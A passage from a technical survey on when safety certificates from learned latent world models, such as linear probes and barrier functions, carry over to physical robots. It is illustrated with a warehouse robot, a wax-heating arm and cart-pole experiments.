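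The warehouse developers could run their own control task. If their recordings cover 60 aisles, they could assign each aisle a random label and train the probe to predict it from the latent state. If the probe succeeds, it can tell individual aisles apart, and its score on the real task may come partly from learning which aisles were busy during recording. Testing on held-out images from the same 60 aisles wouldn't reveal this, but testing on images from a new warehouse would.

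If a probe computes a concept itself instead of reading it from the encoder's representation, it undermines an interpretability experiment meant to show what the encoder represents. This matters less in a safety argument, because soundness depends on the encoder and the probe together. For that purpose, a large probe that is right in every reachable situation is better than a selective one that isn't. Low selectivity, meaning that the probe fits random labels nearly as well as real ones, is still a useful warning because such a probe can also fit accidental patterns in the training set.

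Another argument for simple probes is that they are stable under changes of coordinates. If a rotation Q turns a model into its equally good rotated copy, the linear probe with weights w becomes the linear probe with weights Qw and gives every image the same score as before. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that few families of probes have this stability. If a family forms a finite-dimensional linear space, and every invertible linear change of coordinates and every shift maps the family to itself, then it consists of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the case of degree one. This is a good reason not to choose a probe that depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, but stability doesn't make any particular probe accurate.

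### Linear decoding without linear structure

Even a linear probe can succeed for a reason that has little to do with what the encoder has learned. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, start from a classical result about random features. For any reasonably smooth quantity, some weighted sum of d random, untrained nonlinear functions of the image approximates it, with an expected squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/d. With enough of these functions, a linear probe can therefore decode the quantity without any training of the features.

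They contrast this with a much stronger property, in which the true factors behind the images, such as the positions of objects, account for most of the variation in the latent state. Let u be the list of factors, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The property holds if

z = Wu + μ + ε,

where W is a fixed matrix, μ is a constant, and the remainder ε is uncorrelated with u and small on average compared with Wu. Kutluozen and colleagues call such an encoder a "linear world model", although their definition involves no dynamics.

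To tell the two cases apart, they reverse the probe and predict the latent state from the factors. Their "reverse R²" is the share of the latent state's variance that a linear function of the factors explains. In a simulation with two factors and 1,024 features, a linear probe decoded the factors perfectly from both a network with random weights and a trained one, but the reverse R² was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for the trained one. When the network was trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the probe decoded the factors equally well but the reverse R² was 0.78.

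The reverse score can be low for a single concept even when the latent state encodes that concept perfectly. Suppose a latent state consists of 192 uncorrelated numbers with equal variance, one of which is exactly the person's distance from the robot. A linear probe can recover the distance perfectly, but the distance explains only 1/192 of the state's variance, about 0.5 per cent. LeWorldModel is trained towards this kind of even spread, so a low reverse score there would not indicate a poor encoder. Kutluozen and colleagues account for this by proving a ceiling on the score, which is the share of variance in the r largest principal directions, where r is the number of independent factors. In the example the ceiling is also 1/192, so the distance has the highest score possible.

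The last two diagnostics in their proposal test whether the leading directions of the latent state are linear functions of the factors, and whether a probe trained on one visual style works on another. For the second test, they built SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. The same list of numbers sets a scene's layout in both styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld, which have 10,000 images each.

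On these scenes, linear probes on DINOv3, an image encoder, recovered the positions of the people and animals with an average R² of 0.88. With random weights, the same architecture reached 0.33, or 0.66 when the probe was better tuned. Reverse R² differed by a larger factor, at 0.18 for the trained encoder and 0.02 for the random one. Relative to the ceiling in AquaWorld, the positions accounted for 35 per cent of the attainable share in the trained encoder and 5 per cent in the random one. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, trained encoders reached 28 to 36 per cent. Training thus adds a good deal of structure but leaves these encoders far from the strong property. Within the DINOv3 family, probes recovered positions better from the largest model than from the smallest (0.914 against 0.855), although positions accounted for less of the largest model's variance (0.169 against 0.257).

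The change-of-style test gives the most relevant result for a safety probe. Kutluozen and colleagues centred the latent states separately for each style, trained a probe in one style and tested it in the other. The correlation between estimated and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. The R² of the unadjusted estimates fell as low as −58.8 because the scale of the latent states differed between styles. Rescaling the probe's output using examples from the new style raised R² to 0.16 for one direction of transfer and 0.31 for the other. With a fixed threshold, such a change of scale can flip a safety probe's decisions even when the probe's direction in latent space is still correct.

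These results concern image encoders without a dynamics model, and they are less clear on some standard benchmarks. On two of the three that Kutluozen and colleagues tried, trained encoders decoded the factors better than random ones but had lower reverse scores. A factor that the encoder stores faithfully along a curve also scores low. Kutluozen and colleagues expect probe directions from encoders that fail their tests to work on familiar data and degrade under shift, but they have not tested this. The study's main consequence for the soundness condition is that developers can't cite a linear probe's success as proof that the encoder has organised its latent space around people.

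### A proposed check before deployment

All of these methods examine a probe after training. In *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, Huang (2025) proposes the Spectral Identifiability Principle, a condition that developers could check before relying on a probe. The condition is that there are enough samples to find the part of latent space in which the probe works.

The calculation starts from the matrix Γ = E[zzᵀ], which records how strongly the latent states extend in each direction. Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … measure this extent, and the k directions with the largest eigenvalues form the subspace that the probe uses. Developers have only an estimate Γ̂ from n samples. Let Δ be the size of the estimation error and let the gap be the drop after the k-th eigenvalue:

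Δ = ‖Γ̂ − Γ‖,  gap = λₖ − λₖ₊₁.

The probe counts as stable under the principle if Δ, the error in the estimated matrix, is smaller than the gap, the drop in eigenvalues between the main directions and the rest. When the drop is clear, a small error can't mix up the two groups. The angle θ between the true and estimated subspaces satisfies sin θ ≤ Δ/gap, so with a gap of 0.2 and an error of 0.05, the subspace is off by at most about 14 degrees. Δ shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so halving the bound Δ/gap takes about four times as many samples.

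Huang then uses the angle to bound the probability that the estimated probe disagrees with the best linear probe in the true subspace. This probability is at most a constant times (Δ/gap)^κ, where κ describes how rarely cases fall close to the decision boundary. The main limit of the result is that it only compares the estimated probe with the best linear probe. If the best linear probe misses 15 per cent of occupied aisles, a warehouse probe that passes the check will reliably miss about 15 per cent too.

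The condition can also pick out the wrong subspace. Γ does not include the labels, so its largest directions are those in which latent states extend most, whatever the cause. In a warehouse, these directions might reflect the lighting and the shelves, while a distant worker contributes almost nothing. The problem is worse for a model like LeWorldModel. If its training spread the latent states perfectly evenly, all eigenvalues would be equal, so the gap would be zero and the condition could never hold, however good the probe.

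Huang presents the principle as sufficient but not necessary, so a probe that fails the check may still be stable. The experiments used 100 to 1,000 artificial samples from known distributions, for which Δ can be computed exactly. Nobody knows Γ for a real encoder, and developers would have to estimate Δ as well. The check is still worth running because it could catch a probe trained on too few images, but it doesn't test whether the labels are right or whether the encoder has kept the information about the worker.

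### The melting wax

An experiment with a robot arm shows what can happen when the relevant information is missing. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had the arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax must not exceed 72 °C. A colour camera and an infrared camera, which registers heat, filmed the pan from the arm's wrist. The team recorded 180 runs in which a person steered the arm up and down, and labelled a moment unsafe when the average infrared brightness of the wax passed 0.75, which corresponds to 72 °C. Colour images often show the wax melting when it overheats, but they do not show its temperature.

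Kim and colleagues wanted to know how much each camera reveals about safety. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which an observation X reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the uncertainty before seeing the image and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left afterwards. The second term is hard to compute, but a probe provides a bound on it. Train a linear probe on the encoded images, let it state a probability Q(Y | X) for each label, and take its average penalty −log Q(Y | X) on the true labels. This penalty, the cross-entropy, equals H(Y | X) plus a term that measures how far the stated probabilities are from the true ones. That term is never negative, so

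I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

A better probe can only tighten the bound. Dividing by H(Y) gives a score whose highest possible value is 1.

The information score corrects a weakness of plain accuracy, which can be high even when a probe cannot tell safe images from unsafe ones. Suppose one image in ten is unsafe, so that the label entropy H(Y) is 0.469 bits. A probe that assigns a 10 per cent risk to every image always answers "safe" and is right 90 per cent of the time. Its cross-entropy is also 0.469 bits, so its information score is zero. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rates on safe and unsafe images, is 0.5.

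| Measure | Colour | Infrared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.870 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.626 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| Normalised information | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |

The colour probe had an accuracy of 0.870 but may have missed most of the overheated images. Its balanced accuracy was 0.626, so its hit rates for the two kinds of image add up to 1.252. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the same two rates, so the higher one must be at least 0.870, which leaves between 0.252 and 0.382 for the lower one. If the lower rate belongs to the overheated images, which were probably the rarer kind, the probe missed between 62 and 75 per cent of them. These figures are rough because Kim and colleagues evaluated the probe on a tenth of 40 recordings. Infrared also had an advantage over colour, because the labels came from the infrared camera.

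They then built latent safety filters and ran each 20 times. The arm's ordinary policy was to hold the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to override it and lift the pan. The filter that used both cameras lifted the pan every time. The colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20 trials (85 per cent).

The colour-only filter intervened before these failures, at an average brightness of 0.587, well below the limit, but its backup policy then left the pan where it was. A separate test of predictions 16 steps ahead suggests why. The colour model wrongly predicted safety in 1.8 per cent of all cases, about the same as the 2.0 per cent for the model with both cameras. But it wrongly predicted overheating in 14.9 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for the two-camera model. In one recording it predicted that the wax would overheat even as the arm lifted the pan away. If the model predicts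 overheating whether the arm lifts the pan or waits, the backup policy has little basis for choosing to lift.

False alarms can therefore be dangerous when standing still is unsafe. In the warehouse, a robot that wrongly refuses to enter an empty aisle just stops. But a robot over a hotplate has to move, so it needs a model that can tell a good escape from a bad one. A soundness condition on the probe alone does not guarantee that ability.

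### The estimation gap and its partial repair

Kim and colleagues call this problem an estimation gap, meaning that the observations are insufficient to determine whether the system is currently violating the safety constraint. (They distinguish it from a prediction gap, which they study by having the arm pour rice from an opaque bottle.) Engineers who choose a state variable such as temperature by hand know when they can't measure it and can track their uncertainty about it. A learned latent state may not represent temperature at all, in which case nothing in the model shows that it is missing.

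A simulation isolates the effect using a vehicle that starts on a hot disc and must leave before it overheats. Infrared images show the vehicle's heat directly, while colour images show burn marks only after it has left the disc. The filter drove the vehicle off the disc in time when it had infrared images. Given only colour images, it kept the vehicle on the disc, where no burn marks could appear, and the vehicle overheated.

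For the wax, the team tried a fix that needs no infrared camera during operation. The encoder received only colour images, but during training the model also had to reconstruct the matching infrared images. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Its predictions had an F1 score of 0.943, compared with 0.899 for the colour-only model and 0.986 for the model with both cameras.

The information score was 0.15, slightly below the original 0.221. Kim and colleagues had expected no improvement, because a new training target adds no information to a colour image. The repaired filter's timing also stayed poor. It stepped in at an average brightness of 0.522, with about three times the spread of the filter with both cameras, which stepped in at 0.695 on average, just short of the limit. The repaired filter had learned that lifting the pan helps, but it still could not detect how hot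 the wax was. Kim and colleagues could not determine whether the benefit came from a better latent state or from better dynamics.

### Probe, encoder or observation

The colour camera's score of 0.221 leaves 0.779 of the uncertainty unexplained, and there are three places where it could have arisen. Write o for the image and z for its encoding. Since the encoder computes z from o, z cannot contain more information about the label than o does, and the probe's bound cannot exceed what z contains. The shortfall therefore splits into three parts, none of them negative:

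H(Y) − bound = [H(Y) − I(Y; o)] + [I(Y; o) − I(Y; z)] + [I(Y; z) − bound].

The terms are the losses in the observation, the encoder and the probe, in that order. A probe score gives only their sum. In the wax experiment, the physics of the set-up suggests that the loss is in the observation, as does the fact that infrared training did not raise the score. But the score would be the same if the colour images had shown the temperature and the encoder had discarded it.

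In simulations, researchers can isolate each loss. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave two CartPole models a single image at a time, which shows where things are but not how fast they move. The error of a velocity probe rose to about 130 per cent of a chance baseline, and fell to between 1 and 2 per cent once they supplied the true velocities, so the loss was in the observation. In another test, they passed the full physical state through a scrambling function that a perfect encoder could undo. After two layers of scrambling, LeWorldModel's latent states gave less accurate positions and the controller failed. The input still contained all the information, so that loss arose in training the encoder. In the modular division experiment, the network's output stage extracted information that the linear probe could not, so the loss came from the probe.

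The warehouse developers have no simulator to settle the matter, but they can try substitutes. A larger probe on the same latent states may recover what a linear one missed. A detector trained directly on the images may find people whom the encoder dropped. *Mind the Gap* (2026) turns latent states back into pictures to see whether the scene is still recognisable, which would reveal a complete loss of visual information but could easily overlook a worker twenty pixels tall. A second sensor, such as an infrared camera, can show that the colour image was what limited detection. A substitute that succeeds shows where the information was lost, and therefore which remedy is needed. A better probe takes little effort, a new encoder means retraining the world model, and a worker hidden behind a pallet calls for another camera. If a substitute fails, the developers have only another lower bound on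 the available information, and the image may still contain a person whom none of their networks has learned to find.

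## When a certificate on latent states holds for the physical system

### Fibers

An encoder may map an empty aisle and an aisle with a distant worker to the same 192 numbers. Mathematicians call the set of all inputs that a function sends to one output a fiber. Here the inputs are physical situations and the output is a latent state z. Write g(x) for the image that the camera records in situation x. (The camera had the letter h earlier. From here on, h stands for a safety function, as in most of control theory.) The fiber over z is

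{x : E(g(x)) = z}.

A probe, filter or monitor that reads only the latent state gives every situation on a fiber the same verdict. To prove this, let r be the function that turns a latent state into a verdict, and let x and x′ lie on the fiber over z. Then

r(E(g(x))) = r(z),
r(E(g(x′))) = r(z).

The proof also works if r takes the proposed action as an input, as Mootz and colleagues note in their comparison of three filter designs. It covers a linear probe, a very large network and the value function of a latent safety filter. If a fiber contains both an occupied aisle and an empty one, any of these functions is wrong about at least one of the two aisles, and a sound function has to reject both.

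Two situations can share a latent state for two reasons. Their images may be identical, so that g(x) = g(x′), as with the worker behind the pallet. The images may also differ in a way the encoder discards, as may happen with a worker who takes up only twenty pixels.

Situations can also match in safety now but differ a moment later. Kim and colleagues had their robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Colour images showed whether rice had already spilled (a normalised information score of 0.962), but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the probability of failure below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that then caused a spill. A model that also received touch readings made this mistake only once. A filter can therefore fail even on a fiber where every situation is currently safe, because it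 has to predict the results of actions.

Real encoders seldom map two different images to exactly the same vector, so few fibers contain more than one image, but nearly identical vectors cause much the same trouble. If an occupied and an empty aisle lie 0.001 apart in latent space and a linear probe has ‖w‖ = 2, their scores differ by at most 0.002, and a threshold chosen from noisy data is unlikely to fall between them.

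### The induced latent safe set and the model-error margin

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, studied when a proof about a latent model carries over to the physical system. Their encoders read the physical state directly, without a camera. They start from the set S_x of safe physical states and discard every latent state to which some unsafe physical state maps. What remains is the induced latent safe set,

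S_z = (E(S_xᶜ))ᶜ,

where the superscript c means everything outside the set. One unsafe state excludes its whole fiber, along with any safe states on it.

A probe is sound if every latent state it accepts from a reachable situation lies in S_z. The most permissive sound probe for a given encoder therefore accepts exactly the reachableSTATES in S_z. If the encoder discards all information about people, every empty aisle shares its latent state with an occupied one, so the only sound probe rejects every aisle.

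To show that a moving system stays safe, Lutkus and colleagues use a barrier function φ. It assigns each latent state a number, and the certified states are those with φ(z) ≥ 0. Under the latent model and the chosen controller, φ must satisfy

rate of change of φ ≥ −αφ

for some constant α > 0. With α = 2, the value may fall by at most 1 per second when it is 0.5 and by at most 0.1 per second when it is 0.05. The system has to slow down as it approaches the boundary, so it never crosses.

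The true latent state doesn't move exactly as the model predicts. Let γ be the largest gap between its true and its predicted rate of motion, and let L be the steepest slope of φ. The gap can lower the rate of change of φ by at most Lγ, which leaves

rate of change of φ ≥ −αφ − Lγ.

The right-hand side is zero at φ = −Lγ/α, so φ can't fall any further. Model error therefore weakens the guarantee by a margin of σ = Lγ/α.

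In one simulation, a controlled car has to keep a distance of at least 4.5 from a car driving straight. The latent state holds the relative position of the two cars and the heading of the controlled one, and φ is the distance minus a target value, so L = 1. An unmodelled disturbance moves the controlled car at a speed of at most 1, so γ = 1. With α = 2, the margin is 0.5. A filter that enforces a distance of 5 in the latent model therefore keeps the real distance at 4.5 or more, and it did so even when the disturbance always pushed the cars together.

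The designers chose this encoder by hand. It drops the absolute positions of the cars, but their relative position determines the distance between them, so every fiber is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe. In general, the theorem assumes that the region φ ≥ −σ lies inside S_z. For a learned encoder and a safety predicate about people, that assumption is the soundness condition with a small margin added.

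Lutkus and colleagues also tried a learned encoder on balancing a pole on a cart. They checked the conditions of their stability theorem on a grid of points over approximate sets, and they state that this doesn't rigorously verify the system.

### Learned encoders with access to the true state

*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) makes a proof about a learned latent space hold for the physical system by restricting both the encoder and the problem. It assumes that the system's full state is observable and that the unsafe regions are known convex sets, and it uses an encoder network that computes convex functions. The method samples points from each unsafe region, encodes them, draws the smallest convex shape around the results and enlarges it slightly. With high confidence, the enlarged shape contains everything that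 the unsafe region maps to. The method then divides the latent space into cells and identifies those from which the system provably reaches its goal without entering an unsafe cell.

One test system is a simulated robot with two position coordinates and 24 range readings, which the encoder compresses to two numbers. The proof covered about 48 per cent of the latent space by volume, with a confidence of at least 99.99 per cent. The result transfers from latent space to the physical system. This depends on having a formula for the unsafe set in terms of the encoder's inputs, which exists for obstacles on a floor plan but not for images that show a person.

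Even with access to the state, model error can invalidate a guarantee. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie et al., 2026) used three linear probes as barrier functions for a simulated drone that carries a load through a gate. The largest model error in 547 validation steps was 2.46. After accounting for this error, the probes' margins were −2.33, −1.48 and −0.67, so formally none of the three guarantees carried over. The filter still worked well in practice. When it used the worst probe score over all states compatible with the measurement error, the drone passed the gate without a collision in 5 of 5 trials, compared with 1 of 5 when it used only the estimated state.

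Measurement error and the fiber are separate reasons the filter is uncertain about the true state. A better sensor shrinks the set of states compatible with a measurement, but it doesn't shrink a fiber that exists because the encoder discards information the sensor provides.

### A system that no latent certificate can cover

Could a learned model be perfectly accurate and its certificate still be worthless? Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove that it could. Their example has two coordinates and a control input u:

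ẋ₁ = u + c·x₂,  ẋ₂ = b·x₁ − a·x₂.

A dot stands for a rate of change. The encoder keeps only x₁, so z = x₁, and x₂ can vary freely along each fiber. True safety is a number h(x), and the state is safe when h(x) ≥ 0. Here

h(x) = (1 − x₁) − ℓ·x₂ with ℓ > 0,

which makes large values of x₂ dangerous. Mootz and colleagues call a latent function φ a certificate if φ(E(x)) ≤ h(x) for every reachable x. This is a graded version of the soundness condition, because φ ≥ 0 then implies h ≥ 0.

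Suppose c = 0, so that x₂ never influences x₁, and a = −1, so that x₂ amplifies itself. Two runs start at x₁ = 0, and the controller does nothing in either. In the first, x₂ starts at 0 and stays there, so h is always 1. In the second, x₂ starts at 0.01 and grows exponentially. With ℓ = 0.5, h reaches zero after about 5.3 seconds and is about −109 after ten.

The latent state is 0 throughout both runs. The latent model ż = u is exact, so γ = 0, and the barrier function 1 − z satisfies its inequality for every α and stays at 1. A certificate would need a value φ(0) below every value h takes in the second run, but h has no lower bound in that run.

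Mootz and colleagues name three conditions that together produce this result: the hidden coordinate is unobservable from z, it is unstable, and true safety has no lower bound along the reachable part of the fiber. The third condition alone rules out a certificate on that fiber. Instability explains how that condition can arise from a small set of starting states. Because the hidden coordinate is unobservable, watching z for longer cannot recover it.

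Small changes to the example show that each condition matters. If c isn't zero, a monitor can compute the hidden coordinate from the motion of z, as x₂ = (ż − u)/c, although with c = 0.01 this multiplies the measurement noise by 100. If a is positive and x₁ is bounded, x₂ stays bounded too. If h contains ℓ·tanh(x₂) instead of ℓ·x₂, h is bounded below along the fiber, because tanh never exceeds 1. Then φ(z) = 1 − z − ℓ is a valid certificate, and for ℓ = 0.5 it certifies every state with z ≤ 0.5.

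The warehouse predicate has a lower bound too. If h is 1 for an empty aisle and −1 for an occupied one, the constant φ = −1 counts as a certificate, although it never certifies anything. The impossibility result therefore doesn't literally apply to the warehouse robot. The robot's problem is that some fibers contain both empty and occupied aisles, so a sound certificate can accept few latent states or none.

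Since z and u are the same at every moment of the two runs, so is any function of their history up to the present. A monitor that uses only z and u therefore can't tell the runs apart, whether or not h has a lower bound. More memory or a larger network wouldn't help, and neither would an alarm that compares predictions with observations in latent space. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) proposes a filter that makes this comparison and becomes more cautious when predicted latent states differ from those inferred from new observations. In the example the difference is always zero, so the filter would never become more cautious. This limit doesn't apply to a monitor that reads the camera images directly, since it can use whatever the encoder drops.

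### Hidden instability after ordinary training

*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can produce an encoder like the one in the example, even though no engineer would deliberately discard the one coordinate that can grow without bound. The paper studies the kind of training that LeWorldModel uses, in which one loss term rewards accurate predictions and the other rewards a bell-shaped spread of latent states. It proves that, for some unstable linear systems, an encoder that discards every unstable direction minimises both terms.

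The proof splits the state into a growing part and a decaying part, and the growing part does not affect the decaying one. An encoder that keeps only the decaying part can predict it perfectly, and a suitable rescaling gives its latent states the required spread, so neither loss term penalises the encoder for leaving out the growing part.

This shows that training can produce such an encoder, but not that it usually does. Toso and colleagues also trained models on images of a cart with a pole. A controller based on a linear approximation of the latent model failed in all ten trials after standard training but succeeded in every trial when they replaced the spread term with a different loss. But two planners that search over action sequences succeeded in at least nine of ten trials even with the standard models, so those latent states kept enough information for planning.

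The new loss trains a network to reconstruct the robot's actions from the latent states at the start and end of a short sequence. In the linear case, if the actions in the data vary enough, perfect reconstruction forces the encoder to keep every direction that the actions can reach in that time. This guarantee is useful for a falling pole but doesn't cover people, whom the robot's motors don't move. In the maze task on which Mootz and colleagues compared filter designs, a world model trained with this loss left an obstacle out of its latent states even though the obstacle was visible in its images.

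### The fiber defect and the transfer bound

A certificate can still be useful if safety varies only a little along each fiber. *Latent Safety Filters* measures this variation. Pick a reference state x_z on each fiber. The fiber defect is

D(z) = sup [h(x_z) − h(x)] over all reachable x on the fiber over z,

the largest amount by which true safety can fall below its value at the reference state. (The supremum, "sup", is the least upper bound.) States that are safer than the reference add nothing to the defect. The barrier function must also not overstate safety at the reference state, so φ(z) ≤ h(x_z). For every reachable x on the fiber, it follows that

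h(x) ≥ h(x_z) − D(z) ≥ φ(z) − D(z).

Model error can let φ sink as low as −σ. Write D without an argument for the largest defect on any reachable fiber. For a system that starts with φ ≥ −σ, the transfer bound is

h(x(t)) ≥ −(σ + D), with σ = Lγ/α.

The true safety value can fall below zero by at most the sum of two margins, one for errors in the latent model and one for differences between states that the encoder can't distinguish.

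The bound still allows a violation of size σ + D. To turn it into a guarantee, the designers have to subtract σ + D from the barrier function and check that the controller can still satisfy the inequality at the stricter boundary. In the example with the two cars, suppose the encoder blurred their positions, so that the true distance could be up to 0.3 less than at the reference state. The filter would then have to enforce a distance of 4.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 5.3.

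Mootz and colleagues apply the bound to their two-coordinate system, this time with a hidden coordinate that converges. They set a = 0.8, b = 1, c = 0 and ℓ = 0.5, with no control input. The visible coordinate stays at 0.5, so the latent barrier 1 − z is 0.5 throughout. The hidden coordinate starts between −0.5 and 0.8 and moves towards 0.625, where 0.5 − 0.8·x₂ = 0, so it never exceeds 0.8.

At the reference state (0.5, 0), true safety is 0.5. At the worst state, (0.5, 0.8), it is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. The defect is 0.4, and the true floor is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The system is safe, but with only a fifth of the margin that the latent barrier suggests. As a gets smaller, the hidden coordinate settles at higher values:

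| a | Upper limit of x₂ | Latent barrier | Defect | True floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | none | 0.5 | infinite | none |

The latent barrier is the same in every row, because it depends only on z.

One can also bound the defect D without examining each fiber if differences between hidden states shrink at a steady rate a. Suppose the hidden part starts within V₀ of zero and the visible part pushes it with a strength of at most κ. The hidden part then stays within V₀ + κ/a of zero, so two states on one fiber are at most twice that distance apart. Multiplying this maximum separation by the slope of h along the fiber gives a bound on D. For a = 0.8, the bound is 0.5 × 2 × (0.8 + 0.5/0.8) = 1.425, more than three times the true defect. This proves that the defect is finite, but the bound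 is far too large to certify a system whose barrier value is 0.5.

### Safety-detectability

For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues show almost exactly when the defect is finite. Let ẋ = Ax + Bu and z = Cx, where A, B and C are fixed matrices. Some directions of the state may never affect z. If two states differ only along such a hidden direction, the controller receives the same z from both and applies the same input to both. Their difference d therefore evolves as ḋ = Ad, whatever the controller does. Apart from borderline cases, every mode of this difference either decays or grows.

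When h is a linear function of the state plus a constant, Mootz and colleagues call it safety-detectable if it doesn't depend on any hidden mode that grows. In the two-coordinate system with c = 0, the hidden coordinate enters h with weight −ℓ. Safety is detectable there if a is positive, and it would be detectable even with a negative a if ℓ were zero. An encoder may therefore discard any mode that decays, and may discard a mode that grows if safety doesn't depend on it.

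Ordinary detectability, a standard notion in control theory, is stricter than safety-detectability because it allows no hidden growing modes. Control theorists have a weaker version for cases where only some function of the state matters. *Unified Eigenvalue-Eigenspace Criteria for Functional Properties of Linear Systems* (2026) calls this version functional detectability, and safety-detectability applies it to the function h.

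If h is safety-detectable, and the visible part of the state and the set of starting states are bounded, then the defect is finite and every calibrated barrier function transfers with a finite margin. If h is not safety-detectable, no continuous certificate exists, given some mild conditions on the starting states. The proof of this second claim compares a state with two neighbours, each a tiny distance away in opposite directions along a hidden growing mode. All three states produce the same z forever. Because h is linear apart from a constant, the safety value h falls below the original state's value at one neighbour by as much as it rises above it at the other. This difference grows without limit, and a certificate would have to stay below the lower value.

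Engineers can run this check before they train a controller or a barrier function, since it needs only A, C and the weights in h. A failed check is a reason to change the encoder, because no controller that acts on z can fix the problem. For the warehouse robot, however, nobody has matrices that describe how people walk or how their image enters the latent state.

### Encoders for a cart and a pole

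Mootz and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated cart that balances a pole on a track reaching 2 metres to either side. Safety depends only on the cart's position p, through h = 1 − |p|/2. They first used an encoder that keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity and drops everything about the cart. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on the force applied to the cart but not on the cart's position or velocity, so the latent model can be exact.

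Two runs started with the same tilt of 0.1 radians. One cart stood still at the centre, and the other was 1.5 metres off centre and moving at half a metre per second. The two runs had identical latent histories and identical model errors throughout, but the carts left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds. The hidden motion is one of the borderline cases that the linear theorem leaves out, since a cart with a constant speed moves away steadily rather than exponentially. True safety still has no lower bound on the fiber, so there is no certificate.

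They then trained two variants of a small encoder that compresses the four state variables of the cart and pole to two numbers. The plain variant learned to predict its own latent dynamics and to imitate an expert controller. The other variant added a loss for recovering the cart's position from the latent state with a linear readout, which amounts to training a linear probe together with the encoder. They trained each variant with 30 random seeds. With one plain encoder, the cart left the track, so they excluded that encoder from the comparison.

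| Measure | Plain encoders | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the cart position read from z | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Latent-model error, mean | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Estimated fiber defect, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a non-vacuous estimated bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Mootz and colleagues lowered each barrier function until it no longer overstated safety at any recorded state. Its highest possible value is therefore 1 minus the amount lowered, which differs between encoders. The estimated bound is non-vacuous if this value exceeds σ + D, because it would then imply safety on some stretch of track. For the plain encoders, the average σ of 0.195 and the median defect of 0.803 sum to 0.998, so even without the lowering, the barrier function could exceed this sum by at most 0.002. For the encoders with a safety readout, the corresponding sum is 0.377.

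The estimated defects separated the two groups of encoders completely. The ranges of latent-model error overlapped, and the average error was somewhat larger for the encoders with the better bound, so a developer who chose an encoder by prediction error alone could easily have picked one with the worse bound.

The plain encoders also show that we can learn little about fibers from an average probe score. The average error was only 14 centimetres on a track 4 metres wide, but in the worst pairs of recorded states, the latent states were less than 0.05 apart even though one cart was near the centre of the track and the other was about 1.5 metres from the centre.

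A vacuous bound did not imply poor control, since 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track in every test run. The exception, the excluded encoder, is suggestive because its estimated defect was 0.75 and, in its failed run, the latent barrier was still 0.26 when the cart reached the end of the track.

The counts in the table also depend on the choice of α. With α = 1 instead of 4, the margin for model error is four times as large, and only 3 of the 30 encoders with a safety readout have a non-vacuous bound. With α = 8, all 30 do. No plain encoder has one at any of the values tested. The method may also be too strict for the plain encoders, because it lowers the barrier function to fit all recorded states and then also subtracts the estimated defect.

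### The second premise with a margin

The transfer bound replaces the soundness condition, the second premise of the argument about probes, with a weaker one. The encoder may lose some information about safety, as long as the threshold is high enough to cover the loss. The bound also gives developers a quantity to reduce during training, and on the cart the safety readout reduced it by more than a factor of ten.

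The margin helps much less with a yes-or-no predicate. Let h be 1 for an empty aisle and −1 for an occupied one, and take the empty aisle as the reference state. If the same fiber also contains a state with an occupied aisle, the defect is 2. The barrier value is at most 1, so no threshold can cover the defect, and the filter must reject the whole fiber, as the induced latent safe set requires. A graded function, such as the distance in metres from the aisle to the nearest person, would be more useful.

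Developers can define such a function on a floor plan, but to compute the defect they also need to know which physical situations share a latent state. For that they need the true state of every reachable situation and a description of how the camera turns that state into an image. The encoders for the cart read the true state directly, and their training used true positions and velocities, which an image-based world model doesn't have.

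Even with this information, Mootz and colleagues only estimated the defect. They looked for the largest drop in safety between recorded states with nearly equal latent states, searched along parts of the fibers for larger drops, and kept the larger of the two results. Both methods can overstate or understate the defect, so they present the numbers as a diagnosis of the encoders and certify none of them.

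The warehouse developers could do something similar by having staff wear position tags during recording. The encoder is unsuitable if two recordings have almost the same latent state but the nearest person is 8 metres from the aisle in one and inside it in the other. Failing to find such a pair doesn't rule one out, because the recordings may not include the situation that would produce it. The evidence that the defect is small is then statistical, like the evidence for the probe itself.

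Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, plan from camera images without access to the true state. They use conformal calibration on held-out examples to bound the errors of both the latent model and the safety classifier. The resulting guarantee holds with a chosen probability for cases that resemble those examples, but not necessarily for every state on a fiber.

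## Statistical guarantees for a probe's miss rate

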